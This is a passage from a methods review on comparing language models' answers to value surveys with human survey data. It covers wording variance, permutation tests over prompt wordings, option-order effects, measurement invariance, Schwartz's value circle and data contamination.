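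$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{MR}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. With one wording and unlimited runs, the variance is still $\tau^2$, which cannot be estimated from the data. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about models that grade text, noting that repeating a fixed prompt can give perfect agreement (1.000) while leaving the error from the phrasing of the instructions unmeasured.

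Suppose a model's average answer over all wordings exactly equals a known human mean, and the shifts caused by wording have a standard deviation one fifth that of single runs. A researcher uses one wording and tests the gap between the model's average on that wording and the human mean against the standard error over runs.

| Runs of one wording | False positive rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
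| 100 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 92% |

Extra runs with a single wording measure that wording's effect more precisely, and the test reports the effect as a difference between the model and people. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern when models judge other models' answers. As the number of items grew, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often.

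For a fixed number of answers, $MR$, the second term in the formula is constant, so the best design uses as many wordings as possible and runs each one once. In practice, good paraphrases are harder to get than runs. Either way, the researcher can easily calculate the standard error by treating each wording's average as one observation. The variance of the $M$ averages estimates $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/R$, and dividing it by $M$ gives the whole formula. This calculation assumes that the wordings are a sample from a larger set. If the claim is only about those $M$ wordings, their shifts are part of the result and the first term drops out.

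An index adds another complication. Messing's general formula separates the effect of a prompt version on all items from its effect on particular items. For $N$ items under $M$ versions, the two contributions are

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{version}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item} \times \text{version}}^2}{NM}$$

Rewording the question about God has little effect on a ten-item average if it changes only that answer. But if a new instruction at the top of the prompt makes every answer more moderate, averaging over the ten items doesn't reduce the error. An experiment that rewords the questions but not the instructions would miss this kind of error.

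### How large wording effects are

Studies disagree about how much question wording affects a model's answers, partly because they vary different things. Liu and colleagues found that their eight prompt formats produced inconsistent answers on 56.3% of World Values Survey questions. The changes were usually small. On 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers were the most common option or one next to it. Such changes are less of a concern for a broad average than for a ten-item index, where a one-step change on a four-point item can noticeably move the score.

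For each question, Nguyen and Ahmad measure both kinds of variation as standard deviations, one over ten random seeds with a fixed prompt and the other over 30 prompt versions at temperature 0. Greedy decoding can distort the second figure, because a rewording that moves an answer's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the greedy answer. In a calculation by Evan Miller, cited by Didenko and colleagues, yes probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, but greedy decoding turns each one into 0 or 1 and raises the variance to 1/4. Answer probabilities, or several sampled runs per wording, give a fairer estimate of $\tau^2$.

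Wording hardly matters in some tasks. Messing found that four prompt versions gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and that all the terms involving wording together contributed 2.7% of the variance of the average. But MMLU questions, unlike value questions, have correct answers, which a capable model will find in any wording. In Messing's safety ratings, the general effect of wording was below 0.5%, but the interaction between wording and judging model contributed 12.4%, because the judging models reacted differently to changes in wording.

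*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas, and repeated runs of the same prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the choice of prompt explained 4% and repeated runs 34%. The prompts differed in strategy (some assigned a persona), so paraphrases of a single prompt would explain less than 36% of the variance in originality.

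*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) provides the most direct counter-evidence. Models predicted the answers of 100 survey participants, and the length of the instruction to be "a consistent survey respondent" made little difference. However, the models had seen half of each participant's answers, so the instruction had less chance to affect the predictions. Two of the supposedly different instructions are also identical as printed.

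These studies don't provide a general ratio between $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ that a researcher could reuse. The only safe way to estimate the ratio is to run a small pilot with the actual model and questions, using more than a few wordings. With three wordings, the standard error of the estimate of $\tau^2$ is about as large as $\tau^2$ itself.

### A permutation test over wordings

In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) measured how badly standard tests fail when many simulated respondents get the same wordings. They told ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families to play a shopper with a certain age, gender, job, income and marital status. Each model read a customer's remark, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and answered yes or no to whether it would want the product too. They used 100 personas, 50 wordings of the remark about sneakers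 and 25 of one about boots, and ran every combination 20 times on each model, which produced 1.5 million answers.

Helm and Priebe created a condition with no real difference by splitting the sneaker wordings into two halves and testing one half against the other. The standard method was the sign test, which records whether each persona says yes more often to message A or to message B and treats the results as independent coin tosses. With 50 personas, a split of 33 to 17 is significant. Helm and Priebe repeated the test on 200 random subsets of the data for each model and design.

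The next table gives the results for 50 personas. The false positive rates are for ten wordings with five runs each. The last three columns show how often the permutation test, explained below, found a difference between sneakers and boots. Their headings give the number of wordings, then the number of runs.

| Model | Sign test, false positives | Permutation test, false positives | 5 × 5 | 5 × 20 | 20 × 5 |
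|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 14B | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
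| Qwen 14B | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

For most models, the sign test found a difference more than half the time when comparing sneakers with sneakers, when it should have done so 5% of the time. (Qwen 0.6B was an exception because it always said yes.) This happened because all the personas were given the same wordings. If "trainers" gets more yeses than "athletic casual shoes", it does so for many personas at once, so 50 personas lean the same way for one shared reason. With ten personas, the false positive rate was at most 32%. Adding personas made the problem worse, just as adding runs does with a single prompt.

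Helm and Priebe also prove that the sign test fails, but the model in their proof doesn't quite match the experiment. The printed equations use the same wording shifts for both messages, so the shifts cancel in the difference A − B and would not make the sign test fail. In the experiment, each message has its own wordings, so the shifts don't cancel. The false positive rates in the table are therefore sound evidence, but the proof needs separate shifts for the two messages.

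Their permutation test treats the wording as the unit:

1. Pair each wording of message A with one of message B. For each pair $j$, subtract the share of yeses to B from the share of yeses to A, averaging over all personas and runs. Call the result $d_j$.
2. Average the $M$ differences to get $T$.
3. Give each $d_j$ a random sign, plus or minus, and recalculate the average. Repeat this many times to build the null distribution.
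4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as $T$.

Flipping a sign amounts to swapping the labels A and B for one pair of wordings, which should make no difference if the messages are equally attractive. The test flips all the personas' answers to that pair together, so it doesn't count their shared reaction to a wording as independent evidence.

In an invented example, six wordings give differences of 0.10, 0.06, 0.12, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.05. There are $2^6 = 64$ ways to assign the signs. Only the all-plus and all-minus patterns give an average as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is $2/64 \approx 0.031$. If the 0.03 had been −0.03, four of the 64 patterns would be at least as extreme and the p-value would be 0.0625, so a single small disagreement among six wordings is enough to lose significance at the 5% level.

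With $M$ wordings, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^M}$$

With five wordings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so a test at the 5% level needs at least six wordings to find a difference, however many personas and runs there are. Yet Helm and Priebe report rejections with five, including rates of 0.66 and 0.67 for Qwen 14B. Random flipping can't easily account for these. The printed algorithm doesn't specify the number of flips, but with 1,000 of them, the estimated p-value would be 0.05 or below in only about 6% of the samples in which all five differences have the same sign. A rejection rate of two thirds would require roughly 20 flips or fewer, or a program that departs from the printed algorithm. The five-wording columns are therefore not a sound basis for planning a study.

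The same limit contradicts the paper's theorem that, for any fixed number of wordings, even one, the probability of detecting a real difference approaches 1 as the number of personas grows. With one wording, flipping the sign never changes the size of $T$, so the p-value is always 1. The proof assumes that the critical value ends up strictly below the true effect, but at the 5% level with five or fewer wordings, it ends up equal to the effect. Six wordings remove this problem, but in the experiment's design, adding personas averages out each persona's own reactions and not the shifts that all of them share, so the number of wordings has to grow too. The data are consistent with this. With 20 wordings and five runs, the detection rate for Mistral 3B was 0.42 with 10 personas and 0.35 with 50.

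The advice to add wordings rather than runs still holds despite these problems. Increasing the runs from 5 to 20 barely changed the detection rates, and whatever is odd about the five-wording results affects both columns equally. Using the same number of answers for 20 wordings with five runs each raised the rates for most models, to 1.00 in two cases. This is what the variance formula predicts when $\tau^2$ is the larger part of the error.

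### One model against a human mean

To compare a default model with a population, the researcher has one system instead of many personas, and a survey mean $h$ instead of a second message. For each wording, average the runs to get $\bar{y}_j$, then calculate

$$d_j = \bar{y}_j - h, \qquad T = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} d_j$$

and flip the signs as before. For an index, version $j$ can be a complete questionnaire with every item reworded, and $\bar{y}_j$ the index score it produces.

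The calculation is the same, but its justification is weaker. In the sneaker experiment, swapping two labels guarantees that positive and negative differences are equally likely under the null hypothesis. Here the survey used only one wording, so there are no labels to swap, and the researcher has to assume that the $d_j$ are symmetric around zero. This means that a wording is as likely to raise the score by a given amount as to lower it by the same amount.

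This can fail badly near the end of a scale. Suppose the human mean is 9.9 on a ten-point item, and the model answers 10 under nine wordings in ten and 9 under the rest. The model's average over wordings is also 9.9, so the null hypothesis is true. But six randomly chosen wordings all give 10 with probability $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, and the p-value is then 0.031, so the false positive rate is about 53%. A researcher should plot the $d_j$ before running the test and look for a long tail on one side.

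A one-sample t-test on the wording averages avoids the lower limit on the p-value, so it can reach significance with five wordings. But it assumes a roughly normal distribution, and five values are too few to confirm that. Both methods also treat $h$ as exact, so the survey's standard error has to be accounted for separately.

Generating the wordings also takes care. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote a survey question that ended in an incomplete sentence. Given only the question, the model misread it, and none of its five versions fitted the original answer options. The study therefore included the options in its request and then had a model check each rewrite against them. A rewrite can still fit the options but change the meaning. Helm and Priebe's 50 sneaker remarks include one about running shoes, and replacing "justifiable" with "acceptable"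 could change what a question about abortion measures. If the wordings differ too much in meaning, $\tau^2$ includes those differences and the test becomes less likely to detect a difference in values.

### Option order, scales and forced choices

Changing the answer options can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested 43 models on survey questions. According to Didenko and colleagues' summary of the results, the models favoured whichever answer was labelled "A", and correcting for labels and order moved their choices towards uniformly random ones. Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models often contradicted their multiple-choice answers when they could reply freely.

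Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran the broadest set of changes, on 62 World Values Survey questions and nine models, most of them small and all now old. They asked each version 25 times and counted the questions on which a change left the answer distribution exactly as it was. Here are five of the models:

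| Share of questions with identical results | Options reversed | "Don't know" removed | Middle option added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Paraphrasing changed most models' answers more than replacing words with synonyms did, and paraphrasing combined with reversed options changed them most for all but one model. But an exact match is too strict a standard for a model whose answers vary. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, two sets of 25 runs of the *same* prompt match exactly only 11% of the time. The smaller models answered less consistently, so some of their poor results are sampling noise. Comparing two sets of runs of the original version would have shown how much.

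The direction of the change is better evidence, because noise is equally likely to shift answers in either direction. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last instead of first. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it 27% more often, and Llama 3.1 8B more than 20 times as often.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put such effects on a human scale. They gave five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 four-point questions on which they had answers from 15 countries. They reversed the options, and separately had the models reply with a number or with the full text of an option. The resulting shifts in the average answer often exceeded 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between countries. Their formula for the shift multiplies each mean by its share of the sample before subtracting. With two equal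 groups this halves the true difference, so the effects were probably larger than they look. (With unequal groups, it can also show a shift where there is none.)

The number of options matters too. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time. On a four-point scale without that option, it ranked some countries above others. Khan and colleagues attribute the ranking to the format, although a forced choice might also reveal a slight preference that a neutral option hides. Researchers comparing a model with survey data don't have to settle this. They should give the model exactly the options that people had, because adding or removing a neutral answer would change people's results too.

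Option order is also easier to deal with than wording. An ordered scale has only two sensible orders, so the researcher can use both equally often and average the results. If the model leans towards the last option by the same amount in each order, the two shifts cancel. Didenko and colleagues collect evidence that this works better than repeating the question in one order. In one study of GPT-4 as a judge, six runs in a fixed order agreed with human judgements 60.9% of the time, while three runs in each of two orders agreed 62.5% of the time. The gain is small, but repetition alone does little. In another analysis, going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

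Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on their own benchmark across roles and topics, and 11 of them across two languages and two temperatures. The models' rankings stayed much the same, even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A shift shared by all models doesn't affect a comparison between them, but it fully affects a comparison with a human mean, because the mean from the survey is fixed.

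### People are sensitive to wording too

Survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers depend on how a question is asked. Rupprecht and colleagues recount that people tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it, and that many choose a middle option if there is one. So a model whose answers change with the wording may still have values in whatever sense people do. The objection that a model's score depends on the prompt also applies to human surveys, since a country's score depends on the questionnaire.

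If people and models reacted to wordings in the same way, researchers could even ignore the problem. Let $\tau_m$ be the standard deviation of the wording shifts for the model, $\tau_h$ the same for a human population, and $r$ the correlation between the two sets of shifts. When both answer the same single wording, the variance that wording adds to the gap between them is

$$\tau_m^2 + \tau_h^2 - 2r\,\tau_m\tau_h$$

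If the standard deviations are equal and the correlation is 1, this is zero. Using the survey's original wording would then be enough, because it would affect the model's answers in the same way as people's.

The evidence suggests that the correlation is well below 1. Rupprecht and colleagues found that replacing random characters in a question changed models' answers, while people generally read past such errors. Two dots in Fisher's initials would probably not change many people's opinion of him. The models also favoured the last option in a written list. People usually favour the first, though some research on questionnaires finds that this tendency has little practical effect. When the correlation is zero, the two variances add.

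Averaging the model's answers over many wordings removes most of the model's wording variance, $\tau_m^2$, but leaves the human wording variance, $\tau_h^2$, because the survey average still comes from one wording. Survey researchers can measure $\tau_h^2$ with a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of a question. Giving the model the same two versions would show whether its answers shift in the same direction as people's, and by how much.

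## Whether an index measures the same thing in models and people

Suppose a researcher has averaged over many wordings, and the model's index still differs significantly from the population's. This may be a difference in values, but it may also arise because the questionnaire works differently on the model than on people. Psychologists usually describe the link between a value and an answer with

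$$x_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\,\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the answer to question $i$ and $\eta$ is the strength of the respondent's underlying value. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the change in the answer when the value rises by one unit, the intercept $\nu_i$ is the expected answer at $\eta = 0$, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else.

A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if its answers relate to the underlying value in the same way in each group compared. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) defines this to mean that two respondents who hold the underlying value equally strongly have the same probability of giving any particular answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test weaker versions of this condition, one level at a time.

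| Level | What the groups share | What a researcher may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which questions go with which value | the general structure |
| Metric | also the loadings | how the value relates to other things |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | mean scores |

A comparison of means therefore requires scalar invariance. If the loadings are equal, the gap between a model and a population is

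$$\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}_h = (\bar{\nu}_m - \bar{\nu}_h) + \bar{\lambda}\,(\eta_m - \eta_h)$$

A model that holds a value as strongly as people do, but adds half a point to every answer, will score half a point higher. Unequal loadings also create gaps. If both hold the value with strength $\eta = 2$, but the loading is 1 for people and 0.6 for the model, the model will score 0.8 lower. Adding more runs and survey respondents makes these gaps more statistically significant but doesn't show what causes them.

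The standard test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher fits the equation to both groups, then forces the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts, and checks how much the fit worsens at each step. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1. Sühr and colleagues use 0.95 as the minimum for an acceptable fit, and researchers commonly accept a drop of up to 0.01 per step.

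### The dispute over countries

Human populations often fail this test too. Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Shalom Schwartz reported in 2008 that the European Social Survey's value items had equal loadings but unequal intercepts across 20 countries. In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods found that the World Values Survey's value dimensions were comparable only among a small number of advanced democracies. Rudnev (2016) recalls in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that he and Hermann Dülmer had earlier tried much the same test, and that his models did not converge.

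Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, whose map was in question, rejected the test itself. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel argues that researchers who insist on internal coherence discard indices with strong "external linkages", meaning indices that correlate as expected with other variables. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) add in *Non-invariance?* that much of the non-invariance between countries is arithmetic, because questions answered on a scale with fixed ends cannot correlate equally strongly in groups with different means.

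The highest possible correlation between answers to two yes-or-no questions depends on the share of people who say yes to each one. If half the people in a country say yes to each, the answers can correlate perfectly. If half say yes to one and 95% to the other, the correlation can't exceed 0.23, because nearly everyone who says no to the first question must still say yes to the second. This matters more for models because their averages are often close to the end of a scale. An invariance test can therefore fail because a model's answers are extreme, even if the questions measure the same thing in the model as in people.

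In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that several of Welzel's key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. They object in particular to his treating value indices as *formative*, meaning that the answers make up the score, as prices make up a cost-of-living index. In a *reflective* index, the value causes the answers, as in the equation above. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) still defend the arithmetic argument, with a mathematical proof.

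Even under the formative view, researchers would have to establish the index's linkages separately for models. That view makes any difference in scores a difference in the index by definition, but Welzel takes the index seriously because of its linkages, which researchers found by comparing human societies. A researcher who doubts both views can still report single answers, for example that a model rates homosexuality as more justifiable than Swedes do on average, without assuming that ten questions measure one thing.

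### Answers that barely vary

Researchers who test invariance on models often can't complete the test. With a single underlying value, the covariance between two questions is

$$\text{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \lambda_i\,\lambda_j\,\text{Var}(\eta)$$

The loadings come from these covariances, so respondents have to differ from one another. If every run gives the same answers, every covariance is zero and any set of loadings fits.

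Sühr and colleagues gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, models from 2023. Most of the GPT models' answers did not vary between runs, even at temperature 1. To create variation, the researchers assigned 100 personas (such as "I am a vegan. I practice yoga daily."). The answers then varied but did not group into the questionnaire's five traits. No model's answers fitted any version of the human factor structure well enough for the researchers to compare factor loadings.

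The results for GPT-4 also show why a reliability score can't replace a test of factor structure. Its answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, above the human 0.87. With one factor per trait, its CFI was 0.78 and the human CFI was 0.79, both unacceptable. When the researchers split each trait into its three published subscales, the human CFI rose to 0.90 and GPT-4's fell to 0.55. That contrast is better evidence of a different structure than GPT-4's failure to reach a CFI of 0.95, because the human answers also fell short of it.

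*Plausible but Not Valid* simulated Lithuanian employees with 37 models and compared their answers with those of 263 real ones. Its invariance check had to be dropped because the factor models did not converge reliably. This is a missing result, not evidence against invariance. The study used Tucker's congruence coefficient instead, which compares two lists of loadings, $a_i$ and $b_i$:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

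A value near 1 is meant to show that the factors match, but $\varphi$ is high whenever all the loadings are positive. If the human loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and the model's are the reverse, $\varphi$ is still 0.94. The study therefore shuffled the items to see what values arise by chance. On a scale of engagement at work, 27 of the 37 models scored higher than shuffled items, and 10 did not. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) ran the multigroup test on real and simulated respondents and found that the simulated answers came close to the real medians but did not reproduce the variance structure.

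Personas make a model's answers vary, but the variation comes from the personas themselves. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, generated one persona for every combination of ten cultural traits, 93,312 in all. Trust and happiness are unrelated in this design because every level of one occurs equally often with every level of the other. Yet Greco and colleagues found "very happy" and "most people trusted" together in many regions of the cultural map, and interpreted this as a strong coupling between trust and well-being. A simpler explanation is that both traits raise a persona's self-expression score, so the personas at that end of the map tend to have both. The index's weights would produce this pattern even if the model had no link between trust and happiness.

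### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory suits a test of structure because it makes a more specific prediction than most. It arranges 19 values in a circle, where neighbours such as self-direction and stimulation are compatible and opposites such as self-direction and conformity conflict. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' answers form this circle. They gave Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in a single session, and this was repeated 300 times for each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The human data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

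For each prompt, the researchers correlated the 19 value scores across the 300 runs and placed the values on a plane so that strongly correlated values were close together. They then rotated this arrangement to match the human circle as closely as possible and added up the squared distances between each value's position in the arrangement and its position in the human circle.

| Prompt | What the model learns about its role | Misfit |
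|---|---|---|
| Basic | nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Names | a title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Demographic | age, gender, occupation, hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Generated persona | a short description written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value Anchor | one value that the person holds | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The correlations that Rozen and colleagues report for the Value Anchor prompt, 0.87 to 0.95, are consistent with misfit being calculated as $1 - r^2$, which runs from 0 to 1. The average misfit for 19 points scattered at random would be about 0.92. GPT-4 with the basic prompt scored 0.92 and 0.88 at the two temperatures, so its values were arranged almost at random. Gemma 2 9B had a much lower misfit at temperature 0 (0.42) but not at 0.7 (0.82). Rozen and colleagues note that answers hardly varied under the basic prompt, so the correlations behind these scores are based on little variation.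 For Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0, the correlations could not be calculated because some values did not vary at all.

The Value Anchor prompt works differently: it tells the model to answer as a person who, say, obeys all rules and laws. Rozen and colleagues found that the assigned value gets the highest score and that the other scores fall with distance around the circle, roughly along a cosine curve. This is enough to produce the circle. If value $i$ sits at angle $\theta_i$ and the assigned value at angle $a$, the score is

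$$s_i(a) = c + A\cos(\theta_i - a)$$

and when the assigned values are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between the scores of values $i$ and $j$ is exactly $\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$. Neighbours correlate at about 0.95 and opposites at −1.

The experiment therefore shows that models can reproduce how people combine values when they simulate respondents, but not that a model's own values are organised this way by default. The circle can emerge even without respondents. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) converted the text of the same 57 items into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and recovered Schwartz's value dimensions from them about as well as from human data. A program could therefore pass a test of structure just by giving similar answers to similar sentences.

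### Correlations across runs, groups and models

Libovický, in his comparison of four small open models with World Values Survey respondents, looked at structure on all 143 questions. His *self-correlation distance* starts with two tables of correlations between every pair of questions, one calculated across people and the other across runs. It then combines the squared differences between the two tables into one number. Any two of his six countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. These are the English results for the models against Americans, with sampled answers:

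| Model and answer format | Squared difference in averages | Self-correlation distance | Overall strength of correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, reasoned | 0.022 | 1.62 | 2.80 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.041 | 1.17 | 1.77 |
| Llama 3, reasoned | 0.059 | 1.29 | 1.70 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.059 | 1.56 | 2.55 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasoned | 0.062 | 1.25 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3, number only | 0.073 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
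| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.074 | 2.13 | 3.33 |
| EuroLLM, reasoned | 0.125 | 1.74 | 2.97 |

The human figure for the table's last column is about 1.66. Mistral with reasoned answers was closest to Americans on averages but only sixth of eight on structure. Libovický concludes that the best match on averages often goes with the poorest match on structure. The two measures correlate at −0.389 over all languages and countries, but at about +0.3 in this table, where Mistral with number-only answers was second on averages and first on structure. Averages are therefore a poor guide to structure, but a good match on one doesn't imply a bad match on the other.

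Sampling noise inflates these distances. A correlation from 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.1, compared with 0.02 for 2,596 Americans, so a fair human baseline would use as many people as runs. The smallest value in the table's last column, 0.90, is a rough upper limit on the noise, because noise inflates that column too. If that value were all noise, and noise were equally large everywhere, removing it would reduce Mistral's number-only distance from 1.17 to 0.75, which is inside the human range. Qwen's would fall only from 2.13 to 1.93. The evidence is therefore stronger for the largest structural gaps than for the claim that every model lies outside the human range.

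Apart from noise, correlations across runs and across people have different causes. Religious and secular people differ in lasting ways that make their answers to many questions correlate. Runs of one model have no lasting differences, but their answers can still correlate because each of Libovický's runs was a single conversation, and one that starts with high numbers may continue with them. Even in humans, correlations across people and within one person can have opposite signs. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than slow typists, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster. If a model's correlations across runs don't match those across people, that is therefore evidence against treating its runs as survey respondents, but only weak evidence about what its average score measures.

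Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, correlated questions across group averages instead of across runs. They took ten groups from the World Values Survey, including Germans, women, conservatives and people from the Middle East. They simulated each group with the small model Phi-3, using both a persona prompt and OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions trained further on Reddit posts by members of each group. Each simulated group answered every question 500 times, and they averaged those answers.

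| | Correlation with the human pattern | Typical error per correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 (0.08 to 0.10) | 0.638 |
| Persona prompt | 0.158 (0.15 to 0.17) | 0.679 |
| Human answers, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 |

OpinionGPT came closer to the human answer distributions for most groups, but neither method recovered much of the pattern between questions. The two halves of the human sample agree almost perfectly, so survey noise cannot explain that failure. The ranking of the methods is much less certain. Persona prompts recovered the pattern better, while OpinionGPT made smaller errors. The 95% intervals in brackets come from resampling the 500 answers but not the groups, and every correlation is based on only ten groups, some of which overlap. Replacing the Middle East with East Asia, for example, could change the results by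 far more than the intervals indicate.

A third option is to count each model as one respondent, which is the closest parallel to a human survey. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) did this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires and found that the models differed mainly along one dimension. With 50 respondents, a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, and models from the same developer are far from independent. This approach can show which differences between models an index captures, but it can't establish that the same differences separate models from people.

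### Habits of answering

Tests of structure reveal little about a single default model, so it helps to test specific alternative explanations of its score. One is a tendency to agree, which raises the intercepts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this effect in people, and notes that an earlier test on models covered only 176 questions.

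Sühr and colleagues measured the habit of agreeing with 50 personality statements, some of which describe the opposite of the trait, such as introversion on a scale of extraversion. They reversed the scores of the opposite statements and subtracted the average of those scores from the average for the other statements. The difference is near zero for a consistent respondent, and it averaged near zero across about a million people who had taken the test online. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it was 1.5 on the five-point scale, which corresponds to 0.75 points of extra agreement on every statement. For GPT-4 it was 0.6, which was higher than for 89% of people but not unusual enough to be statistically significant. This test compares one system with many individuals, so it works even when a model's answers never vary.

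If a model tends to give high numbers, the effect on an index depends on whether high answers to each question raise or lower the score. On the cultural map, this tendency makes a model look more traditional on the importance of God and more secular on abortion, so the two errors partly cancel. The homosexuality question has no other question on its axis to offset it in this way. With the illustrative weight used earlier for that question, answers two points too high would move a model about 0.27 units towards self-expression, which is more than the distance between GPT-4o and Finland.

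A habit of staying near the midpoint lowers the loadings instead. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the answers of one simulated respondent had a typical standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a real one, so they used the scale about a third less. Schwartz's correction, which subtracts each respondent's own average, doesn't fix this. If the recorded answer is $a + cx$ instead of $x$, the corrected score is

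$$(a + cx) - (a + c\bar{x}) = c\,(x - \bar{x})$$

The correction removes the constant shift $a$ but leaves the compression $c$. At $c = 0.66$, a gap of two points between benevolence and power shrinks to 1.3, and the model looks more moderate than it would on the human use of the scale. (The imaginary midpoint model in the European Social Survey study was a check for this kind of habit.)

Models may also favour socially desirable answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes 2024 research in which models' personality scores moved up to 1.2 standard deviations towards the socially desirable end as the models saw more items. Reversed statements don't expose this bias, because the desirable answer reverses with them. Comparing a model's answers to a question sent alone with its answers to the same question late in a long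 questionnaire might expose it.

### Knowledge of the survey

The questionnaires, scoring rules and results of the large value surveys are public, so a model may have been trained on them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall items, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a given score. These results show that models can use such knowledge when a task calls for it, but they don't establish that models use it when simply answering the questions.

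*Plausible but Not Valid* offers some evidence against a large effect from memorization. The models it tested could recite at most 4.7% of the items word for word, and those that recalled more did not match people better. But the items were in Lithuanian, and reciting a question is different from knowing how people answered it. For the World Values Survey, exposure to the results matters more than exposure to the questions. A model told to answer as an average Jordanian could score close to Jordan because its training data included Jordan's results. However, in the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust in institutions among Chinese respondents even though those survey results are public, so it was not simply reproducing them.

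Knowledge of the results is a better explanation for a match than for a gap, since a model that copied a population's published answers would be close to it. Answering habits can produce either. The explanations make different predictions for two further tests:

| Explanation of the score | Same question worded the opposite way | New, unpublished question on the same value |
|---|---|---|
| A stated value | answer changes sides | same position |
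| Agreement habit | agrees both times | agrees again |
| Midpoint habit | middle both times | middle again |
| Social desirability | answer changes sides | same position, perhaps weaker when asked alone |
| Knowledge of published results | answer changes sides | match with the population weakens |

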